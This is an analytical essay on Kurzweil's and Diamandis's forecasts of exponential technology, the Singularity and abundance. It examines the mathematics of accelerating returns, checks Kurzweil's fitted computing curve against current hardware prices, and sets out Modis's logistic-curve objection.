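# Forecasts of converging exponential technologies: the claims, the businesses behind them and how they have held up

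## Who makes these forecasts and what they say

Since the 1990s a group of inventors, entrepreneurs and authors has argued that computing, biotechnology, robotics, energy and other technologies improve exponentially and speed one another up, and that they will transform human life within a few decades. The two best-known members are Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis. Kurzweil is an American inventor who built early machines for reading printed text aloud and later joined Google. He forecasts human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and, around 2045, a "Singularity" in which people merge with machine intelligence. Diamandis is an entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs competitions for technical feats. Writing with the journalist Steven Kotler, he forecasts abundance, meaning essential goods and services so cheap that nearly everyone can have them. Both men expect medicine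 to greatly lengthen lives, and in 2009 they announced a teaching institute, Singularity University, to promote these ideas.

Most of the argument over these forecasts turns on which kind of curve a technology follows, and for how long.

### Growth curves and two laws

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Something that grows 7% a year doubles about every ten years, so 100 becomes 200 after one decade, 400 after two and 800 after three. Kurzweil illustrates this with a parable in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The lily pads on a lake double every few days. The lake's owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later (a factor of 128), the pads cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. Kurzweil says most forecasters make the owner's mistake of extending the pace of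 recent years in a straight line, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view.

In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose something grows 10% a year for a decade, 20% a year for the next and 40% a year for a third. It ends up about 465 times its original size, compared with about 17 times at a steady 10%. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed to find this pattern in computing. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

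A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes it for the growth of knowledge as

X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t)

where X is the quantity, X′ its rate of change, r sets the speed and K is the ceiling. While X is tiny, the bracket hardly differs from K and growth is close to exponential. As X approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. Put the lily pads on such a curve, starting at 1% of the lake and nearly doubling at first, and the cover in successive periods runs 2, 3.9, 7.5, 14, 24, 39 and 56%. Pure doubling gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64%, and a full lake before the seventh period is out. For the first three periods somebody measuring the pads would have trouble telling which curve they were on.

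Moore's law, one of two empirical regularities that come up often in this literature, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, first described the trend in 1965 and settled on the two-year figure in 1975. *We Are as Gods* (Diamandis and Kotler, 2026) gives the doubling time as eighteen months, which compounds to a factor of about 100 in a decade, compared with 32 for a doubling time of two years.

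Wright's law is the observation that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright found it in aircraft manufacture in 1936. If the fall is 20% and the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80 and the 4,000th costs $64. Moore's law relates progress to time, but under Wright's law costs stay the same if the factories close for a year, because cumulative production doesn't grow.

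Kurzweil prefers price-performance to transistor counts. Price-performance is how much of a technology's function, such as calculations per second, a fixed sum buys. He argues that it also captures improvements in computer design that transistor counts miss, and it lets him extend the trend back to machines that had no transistors.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered these forecasts through Stanislaw Ulam's memorial essay for his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the modern computer and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. This is one sentence in a long essay, and Ulam does not attribute the phrase to either speaker.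 Kurzweil quotes it as von Neumann's own statement and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, though Ulam wrote only that it was accelerating.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

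Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to such intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this mostly on the steady improvement of hardware. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity and expected only a glut of technical riches without it. He was also less optimistic than later writers who took up the word. He counted human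 extinction among the possible outcomes, and he described a world in which hardware progress flattens in the early 2000s and the Singularity never arrives.

Kurzweil had reached similar conclusions separately. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he forecast machines that greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) dealt with biological and artificial intelligence growing closer. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he made Vinge's word his main theme and set the date at 2045, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases these forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next.

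### Three meanings of "singularity"

By 2007, people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools and described a modest core claim and a stronger one for each. Sandberg later counted nine meanings in the literature and found that most of the discussion fell into the same three groups.

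The core claim of accelerating change is that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. A stronger version adds that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge the claim that the future will become stranger than ordinary science fiction once technology improves on human intelligence. He calls this limit to prediction the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. In the strong form of the claim, the future becomes wholly unpredictable. The argument is that predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing chess as well as it does, so nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do.

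**An intelligence explosion** is the loop Good described, in which smarter minds design still smarter minds. Yudkowsky himself holds this position. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits. The growth need not follow a smooth exponential.

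Yudkowsky usefully observes that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That description is worthless if prediction fails at that point, and if intelligence explodes, progress will far outpace Moore's law.

Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating-change school. Yudkowsky and Sandberg both place him there, and his own definition fits: the Singularity is a future period in which change is so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He writes in *The Six Epochs* that growth rates will stay finite, however steep they look to people living through them. So the common objection that nothing can grow to infinity misses him. (Sandberg complains that the mathematical sound of the word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as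 unphysical.)

The writer Kevin Kelly raised a better objection, that an exponential curve looks the same at every point and therefore has no special moment. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that the Singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that a smooth curve still matters when it reaches levels that change society. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet doubled from 10,000 computers to 20,000, but many more people cared when it doubled from 10 million.

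Kurzweil also borrows from the other two schools. The event horizon is his preferred image, but he uses it to mean that seeing past the Singularity is difficult, whereas Vinge, in his strong claim, says it is impossible. He repeats Good's loop too, describing scientists a thousand times more intelligent than today's who begin by inventing ways to become even more intelligent. He still makes forecasts beyond the Singularity, and writes that by the end of this century nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. That is very close to the 2099 forecast Yudkowsky had in mind.

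### Abundance, and institutions that lag

Diamandis and Kotler write less about superhuman minds and more about living standards. Their books are *Abundance* (2012), *Bold* (2015), *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) and *We Are as Gods* (April 2026). According to the Publishers Weekly review, *Abundance* argues that people are too pessimistic, partly because of cognitive biases and partly because bad news sells. It also argues that exponential technologies let small groups do what once took a government or a large corporation, that newly rich philanthropists pay for some of the work, and that the poorest third of humanity is joining the world economy.

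Diamandis and Kotler use their own label, "exponential technology," for any technology that regularly doubles in performance while its price drops. They explain the doubling by saying that once engineers can express a technology in computer code, it improves along with computing. In *Abundance* they examined computers, sensors, networks, AI, robotics, 3D printing, augmented and virtual reality, biotechnology and blockchain, and predicted that these would soon make it possible to meet everyone's basic needs. They also claim that separate technologies converge, meaning that they combine and speed up one another's progress. One of their examples is a retinal implant that combines computing, AI, chip fabrication and materials science to treat people with macular degeneration.

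Kurzweil promises much the same material benefits through more exotic technology. In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that intelligent nanorobots, machines on the scale of molecules, would overcome pollution and poverty and greatly extend life. He also endorsed *We Are as Gods*.

Salim Ismail, the first executive director of Singularity University, turned the idea into management advice. In *Exponential Organizations* (2014), written with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest, he described companies that produce at least ten times as much as their peers because they organise around accelerating technologies. His readers are executives who fear that such a company will overtake theirs.

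Azeem Azhar, a British technology analyst, accepts most of the premise but worries about the consequences. *The Exponential Age* (2021) uses a looser definition than Diamandis and Kotler do: a technology is exponential if it improves by more than 10% a year, at roughly constant cost, for several decades. At 10% a year, it doubles about every seven years. He finds such technologies in computing, energy, biology and manufacturing. Laws, companies and social customs adapt more slowly, which creates what he calls the "exponential gap". For instance, competition law written for industrial monopolies works badly for digital platforms, and employment law works badly for people who get their work through an app. He proposes rebuilding institutions so that they can keep up.

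These writers differ in emphasis, but none of them thinks technology is harmless. Kurzweil writes that the Singularity will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations. The publisher of *We Are as Gods* (2026) describes it as "equal parts warning and invitation", and one chapter covers the dark side of abundance. Still, Kurzweil and Diamandis put the benefits first. The opening chapter of *We Are as Gods* matches modern inventions to categories of miracle in the Old Testament and presents the main problem as psychological, because people live among these miracles and still feel besieged. Azhar thinks the problem lies in institutions.

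### The dated forecasts

Kurzweil based his 2029 forecast on a series of expected milestones. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to have enough hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010, personal computers to have as much by 2020, and effective software models of human intelligence to exist by the mid-2020s. He concluded that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing with a machine and a person could not tell which was which. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a broader version of the 2029 forecast, in which he expects an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do".

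For 2045, the same text quotes a billionfold increase in effective intelligence through merging with machines. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, published by the Hungarian news portal ma.hu in September 2026, reports that Kurzweil stands by his old timetable but now speaks of a millionfold increase.

Kurzweil's forecast about ageing concerns longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. He now puts it at 2032, Gefen reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026). The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) gives the same year but describes it as the point when humans would stop ageing. That goes beyond the definition, which concerns average life expectancy. People past escape velocity could still grow old or die in accidents.

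| Forecast | Date | Forecaster and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test; in his broader wording, it does whatever any person can do |
| Devices that make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | Kurzweil, in *The Six Epochs* |
| The "end of ageing" | 2032 | Kurzweil, as Gefen reports: longevity escape velocity |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Kurzweil: people merge with machine intelligence and multiply their own |
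| Abundance | No fixed year: "soon" in 2012, under way in 2026 | Diamandis and Kotler: technology can meet the basic needs of every person |

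## How Kurzweil derives accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out the law of accelerating returns most fully in his 2001 essay of that name. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he treats the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. The essay contains a verbal argument about evolution, a few equations, and a curve fitted to a century of computing data. These parts fit together less well than they first seem to.

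### The argument in words

Kurzweil starts with biology, where the stages of evolution got shorter. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion (when many animal body plans appeared) took tens of millions, and Homo sapiens took hundreds of thousands. He regards technology as a faster continuation of the same process, since engineers now use one generation of computers to design the next. He then adds a second feedback, in which people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. He says this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.

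Kurzweil accepts that any single method, which he calls a "paradigm", eventually runs out, and says each one follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, with transistor features a few atoms wide. But computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and each new paradigm took over as the old one slowed. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) explained that as a method nears its limit, research money moves to the alternatives, one of which is usually already working in some niche. For example, engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain a vacuum inside them, and by about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios.

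This explains well why progress needn't stop when one method does, but not why the successor should arrive on time or improve faster than its predecessor. Four transitions in one industry are also a small sample, and Kurzweil chose an industry in which they had succeeded.

It is also unclear what counts as a new paradigm. In 2001 Kurzweil thought it obvious that the sixth would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. *Moore's law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's update of his chart, instead counts the moves from general-purpose processors to graphics chips (GPUs) and then to chips specialised for neural networks. All of these chips are integrated circuits, so they belong to the fifth paradigm in Kurzweil's original count. If any successful redesign can count as a new paradigm, it is hard to test the claim that a new one always replaces the old.

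### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's evidence for the computing part of his argument is a plot of 49 machines. He chose "famous" ones, starting with the equipment for the 1890 US census, and measured their cost in constant dollars. Steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line on the plot's logarithmic scale, but the points curve upwards, so he claims that growth is double exponential.

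In a 2009 oral history for the Computer History Museum, Kurzweil stressed that the progression had been smooth over 110 years, with no visible effect from the Great Depression, either world war or the Cold War.

The length of the record matters because there is a more mundane explanation of Moore's law. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, called it "a set of industry expectations and goals", meaning that chip makers agree on a target and then work to hit it. Such targets can't explain the improvement between 1900 and 1950, when there was no chip industry. So the plot is good evidence that price-performance in computing grew exponentially long before Moore. But it covers one quantity in one field, and a smooth line through 49 points doesn't show what caused the growth, which Kurzweil's equations are meant to explain.

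### The equations

The model has two main variables. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes first that power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He then assumes that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, because better computers help people design the next ones:

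dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, always by the same percentage, so

W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V grows at the same rate. This is ordinary exponential growth, which Kurzweil calls a "regular Moore's Law".

To get the upward bend, he adds spending on computation, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially too, as N = c₃exp(at). New knowledge now depends on the number of machines as well as the power of each, so dW/dt = c₂NV. Write k for the product c₁c₂c₃, and this becomes

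dW/dt = k exp(at) W

Dividing by W shows that the growth rate is k exp(at), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating from time zero gives

W = W₀ exp[(k/a)(exp(at) − 1)]

That is a true double exponential, with an exponential inside the exponent.

The 2001 essay gives a different final formula for knowledge, W = C1 × C2 × (C3^(C6 × t))^(C7 × t), which Kurzweil describes as a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression is a constant raised to t², times another constant, and its growth rate rises linearly. If the rate is 5% a year after ten years, it is about 10% after twenty, 15% after thirty and 20% after forty, whereas a double exponential that also began with 5% and 10% would continue with 20% and 40%. Sandberg repeats the t² form in his review and also calls it double exponential. The error is in the algebra. The model does produce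 double exponential growth, as Kurzweil correctly showed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, where he wrote the model as differential equations.

### How much depends on one exponent

The model's assumptions are a bigger problem. Kurzweil has knowledge growing in exact proportion to existing knowledge. A more general version is

dW/dt = kWᵖ

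where p measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people produce more. Kurzweil's basic model has p = 1. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates, and W grows only as a power of time. If p is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date. Starting from W = 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is W = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)). With k = 0.1, small changes in p make an enormous difference within a century:

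| p | Knowledge after 100 years (starting at 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 1 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | infinite, in year 100 |
| 2 | infinite, in year 10 |

The double exponential is even more sensitive to the value of p. With exponentially growing spending back in the model and p at 0.9, W settles into ordinary exponential growth at a rate of a/(1 − p), with a fixed doubling time. With p at 1.1, the spending only makes W reach infinity sooner. Except in some cases that involve logarithms, Kurzweil's result requires p to be exactly 1.

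Kurzweil calls his assumption that V rises in proportion to W conservative. He argues that innovations multiply one another's effects, because a better circuit and a better processor design each speed up a machine that has both. If so, V should rise faster than in proportion to W. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already worked out the consequences in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He found that V = W gives exponential growth, while V = W² gives infinity in finite time, as does the fully multiplicative version, in which V is the exponential of W. He thought the fully multiplicative version was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge takes more computing.

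In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil shows that any p above 1 produces an infinity, but he rejects that result, arguing that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine given finite matter and energy and that the trends match a double exponential. He also says that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, so doubling the internet makes it more useful to him but not twice as useful. He therefore adds a term W ln W to the growth equation, which gives a double exponential without any growth in spending. This is more of a patch than a derivation. Sandberg notes that raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the infinity back.

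Sandberg also asks why spending in the model grows independently of knowledge. It's a good question, since Kurzweil's verbal argument says that people spend more on computing *because* it has improved. If spending (N) is proportional to knowledge (W), the equation becomes dW/dt ∝ W², and knowledge reaches infinity by a fixed date. So the model avoids a literal singularity only by leaving out the feedback that Kurzweil used to justify the second exponential. Sandberg thinks a growth model that produces an infinity can still have value, because the infinity may just mark the point where something outside the model takes over. Theory can't settle the choice of p, so economists try to estimate it from data on research productivity.

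### The fitted curve

Kurzweil gives a formula that he says matches the twentieth-century data:

CPS/$1K = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

CPS/$1K means calculations per second for $1,000. The part before "− 11.00" is 6 in 1900 and 20.4 in 2000, and it grows by the same percentage every year in between. Since it sits in an exponent, the curve is a true double exponential. Kurzweil prints no measure of how closely the 49 machines follow it. It works out as follows:

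| Year | Exponent | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.00 | 0.00001 (one every 28 hours) | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 9.40 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 16.03 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 17.04 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |

The curve also provides a check on the model. If it is the solution of the equations above, then a must be ln(3.4)/100, or about 0.012, so spending on computation grew by 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold over the century. Real spending clearly grew far more in a century that began with census tabulators and ended with the internet. In an argument from *The Singularity Is Near* reconstructed by the forecasting research project AI Impacts, Kurzweil expected spending to rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year by 2030, or nearly 10% a year. At that pace the model's growth rate would double every seven or eight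 years, whereas on the fitted curve it doubles every 57. Strongly diminishing returns to spending could explain the gap, but the model doesn't include them. The model therefore reproduces the general shape of the data but doesn't explain the numbers.

The curve can be checked against hardware on sale now. In late 2026, $1,000 buys about half of a good gaming graphics card. Stockton (2026) reported in October, in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, that a card with a list price of $999 was selling for $2,000. The card's speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs* lists a peak of 56 trillion operations a second at 32 bits and 900 trillion at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* gives 1,801 trillion, a 4-bit figure that also counts calculations the chip skips when enough of the numbers are zero.

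| Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall against the 2026 curve | Year the curve reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.8 × 10¹³ | about 3,900-fold | 2015 |
| 4-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 245-fold | 2019 |
| 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | about 120-fold | 2020 |

The 4-bit rows are the fairer comparison. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit figures but notes that modern AI training typically runs at lower precision, which is faster. Kurzweil also wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. (His formula has no break at 2000, so this change of unit is invisible in the curve.)

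Two further corrections favor Kurzweil. First, graphics cards are unusually expensive now. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that their prices had risen 35% in three months. Second, he counted in constant dollars, so if he meant dollars of the year 2000, his $1,000 is nearly $2,000 today. At list price, that would buy two cards instead of half of one, but the plain 4-bit shortfall would still be about 60-fold.

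Data-centre chips give a similar result. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. At 4 bits per operation, $1,000 bought 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Kurzweil said in a recent talk that a new NVIDIA chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is also less than 1/200 of the value on his own curve.

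This is still very fast growth. Starting from the curve's value for 2000, the 4-bit figure implies a doubling about every year and a half, and Epoch AI finds a doubling every 1.7 years since 2023. But the doubling time should have shrunk to less than eleven months by now.

*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the accelerating curve. It argues that studies of recent years capture only one paradigm as it flattens, and that ten-year forecasts based on a plain exponential would have been wrong every time over the last century. The author wouldn't want to bet against a curve that, by the post's account, has held for 123 years, and expects price-performance to improve roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with tenfold on an ordinary exponential. However, the post's new data point for 2023, a $270 graphics card, comes to 7.9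 × 10¹³ calculations per second for $1,000, and Kurzweil's printed formula gives about 135 times as much for that year. The post uses its own line, fitted by eye, instead of that formula. A commenter asked how the method would perform if somebody tested it on past data.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

The best-known sentence in the essay is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". Kurzweil gets there by assuming that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Set the rate in 2000 at one year of progress per calendar year. It is then 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches at its close, the total is

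10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

That overstates the total, because the rate is lower for most of each decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10,230 years.

Kurzweil seems to have used closing rates. His essay predicts a century of progress in 25 calendar years, which matches closing rates: 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. Smooth doubling would take about 30 years. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), a summary of a talk, predicts 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, which also matches. The error is less than a factor of two, which hardly matters for a claim of this size. All of these methods give the twenty-first century 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth.

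In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), Kurzweil put it another way. The twentieth century was worth about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, the next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, reads the sequence as continuing in the same way and objects that it quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. If every interval were half the one before, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, the successive intervals are about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

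*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes a stronger objection. Doubling every decade is growth of 7% a year. If progress had always grown at that rate, humanity would have progressed as much between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992, because each doubling period contributes as much as all earlier history. Kurzweil can answer that the doubling was slower in the past, since he thinks the acceleration itself accelerates. That answers the objection for prehistory, but his rule still implies that the 1990s brought as much progress as the previous nine decades of the century together, which included aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer.

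Whether that is absurd depends on what a year of progress means, and Kurzweil uses several measures. One is the time between major inventions. Another is how long an invention takes to spread. He says the printing press took about a century, while mobile phones and the web took only a few years. In 2004 he also wrote that evolution increases "order", which he defined as how well information fits a purpose, without giving a unit for it. These measures can change at different rates. Phones can spread ten times faster than printing presses did without people inventing ten times as much, since a new phone relies on shops, roads and electricity that already exist. If the time for a paradigm shift is four years now and halves every decade, it will be about a day and a half in a century. The figure of 20,000 years follows from an assumed doubling of the rate of progress, but nobody has measured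 that rate.

### Who picks the milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for the doubling outside computing is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic axes. The points fall roughly on a straight line.

Part of that pattern comes from how the chart is constructed. The wait between one event and the next can't be longer than the time from that first event to the present, so recent events must have short waits. People also remember recent inventions in more detail. Someone who lists the web and the mobile phone separately may well count all of Stone Age toolmaking as one event, and will then find acceleration towards the year in which they are writing.

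Kurzweil replied by using other people's lists, including ones from the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and again got a straight line. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but not the charge of recency, because all the list-makers were modern too. Sandberg describes a related dispute over turning points that the forecaster Theodore Modis had collected from several sources. Modis fitted a logistic curve to them, while Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Critics then questioned both Kurzweil's method and whether the data were independent. If the same list can support either curve, it is weak evidence for Kurzweil's.

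### From hardware to intelligence

To turn price-performance into a forecast about minds, Kurzweil needed to know how much computing a brain does. His 2001 estimate multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

From his curve, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. He expected the power of ten billion brains to cost $1,000 around 2049. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he lowered his estimate for one brain to 10¹⁶ for reproducing what its regions do, and put a simulation of the important details of every neuron and connection at 10¹⁹.

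These estimates are uncertain in both directions. One commenter on the LessWrong post thinks 200 calculations a second is at least ten times too many. Kurzweil's general reply is that errors of several orders of magnitude move the date by only a few years. That holds on his curve, where going from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ delays the date by less than nine years, from 2023 to 2031. But if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI finds, a thousandfold error moves the date by about 17 years.

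In the essay, Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for creating a mind. His main plan for the software was to copy the brain's design. He expected robots the size of blood cells to scan living brains from the inside by around 2030. He also argued that the design is compact, because the genome, with its redundancy removed, comes to about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. But he added that a brain's complexity grows more than ten-million-fold through contact with the world. His second suggestion was to train large neural networks and let them read the world's literature, which is closer to how today's language models came about.

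Kurzweil expects the software to be ready when the hardware is. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his reasoning: the resolution of brain scans doubles every year, databases of scans double about as fast, and working models follow soon after the data, so understanding of the brain grows exponentially too. The last step is weak, because twice as many images of neurons don't give researchers twice as much understanding of how people think. Kurzweil's equations don't support this step either, because W in the model is knowledge of how to build computers.

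The 2045 date also depends mostly on hardware. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, with $1 trillion a year going into computing. That adds 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity each year, a billion times what Kurzweil assigns to all human brains together. The choice of a billion, rather than a thousand or a trillion, is a guess about how much machine intelligence it takes to transform society. The dates also don't match Kurzweil's formula, which reaches 10¹⁷ in 2026, about 10¹⁹ in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in 2049.

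## The objection that growth levels off

Kurzweil's dates all require computing to keep growing for decades. The physicist Theodore Modis, who runs a forecasting consultancy called Growth Dynamics, has argued since 2005 that it won't. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of *The Singularity Is Near* for a forecasting journal, Modis accused Kurzweil of extending a straight line on logarithmic paper, a version of the mistake Kurzweil criticises in others. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) sets out the full argument. Modis claims that every natural growth process that looks exponential is the early part of a logistic curve.

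### Why the early years look exponential

It helps to rewrite Sandberg's logistic equation so that r is the growth rate at the start:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K)

K is still the ceiling. The solution is

X = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which X reaches half its ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that adding 1 to it makes no difference, which leaves

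X ≈ K exp(−rt₀) × exp(rt)

Well before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling K and growth rate r is nearly exponential, with a starting level of K exp(−rt₀). We can estimate the starting level and r from early measurements, but not K, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same starting level. If something doubles every two years, a ceiling 1,000 times higher with a midpoint about twenty years later gives nearly the same early curve.

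Modis asks how far logistic growth can get before people notice that it differs from an exponential. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling, the gap is 0.13/0.87, or 15%, which he thinks most readers would accept as a clear difference.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential exceeds logistic by | Ceiling as a multiple of present level |
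|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

A trend that has just begun to bend visibly has about a sevenfold rise left. The arithmetic is right, but a trend that shows no bend has at least a sevenfold rise left and could have a millionfold one.

To get a maximum, Modis also assumes that a process below 10% of its ceiling can't yet have a serious impact on society. He bases this on an analogy with a tree seedling, which is still vulnerable to rabbits when it is less than a tenth of its final height. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he combines the two limits and concludes that any trend that looks explosive today will grow only another seven to ten times. The upper limit rests entirely on the analogy, because the logistic equation doesn't rule out a technology transforming society at 1% of its ceiling.

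### An exponential has no knee

Kurzweil says that many technologies are now near the "knee" of an exponential curve, the stage at which growth starts to look explosive. Modis objects, as Kevin Kelly did, that an exponential has no such point. A quantity growing exponentially at rate r is multiplied by exp(rT) over any period of T years, so compressing the vertical axis by that factor gives the same curve, shifted by T years. When Modis draws a single exponential at four vertical scales, the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

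This is correct, so a claim like "we are at the knee" depends on how someone drew the graph. Kurzweil can claim at most that growth has reached a level that matters to people, which is how he answered Kelly.

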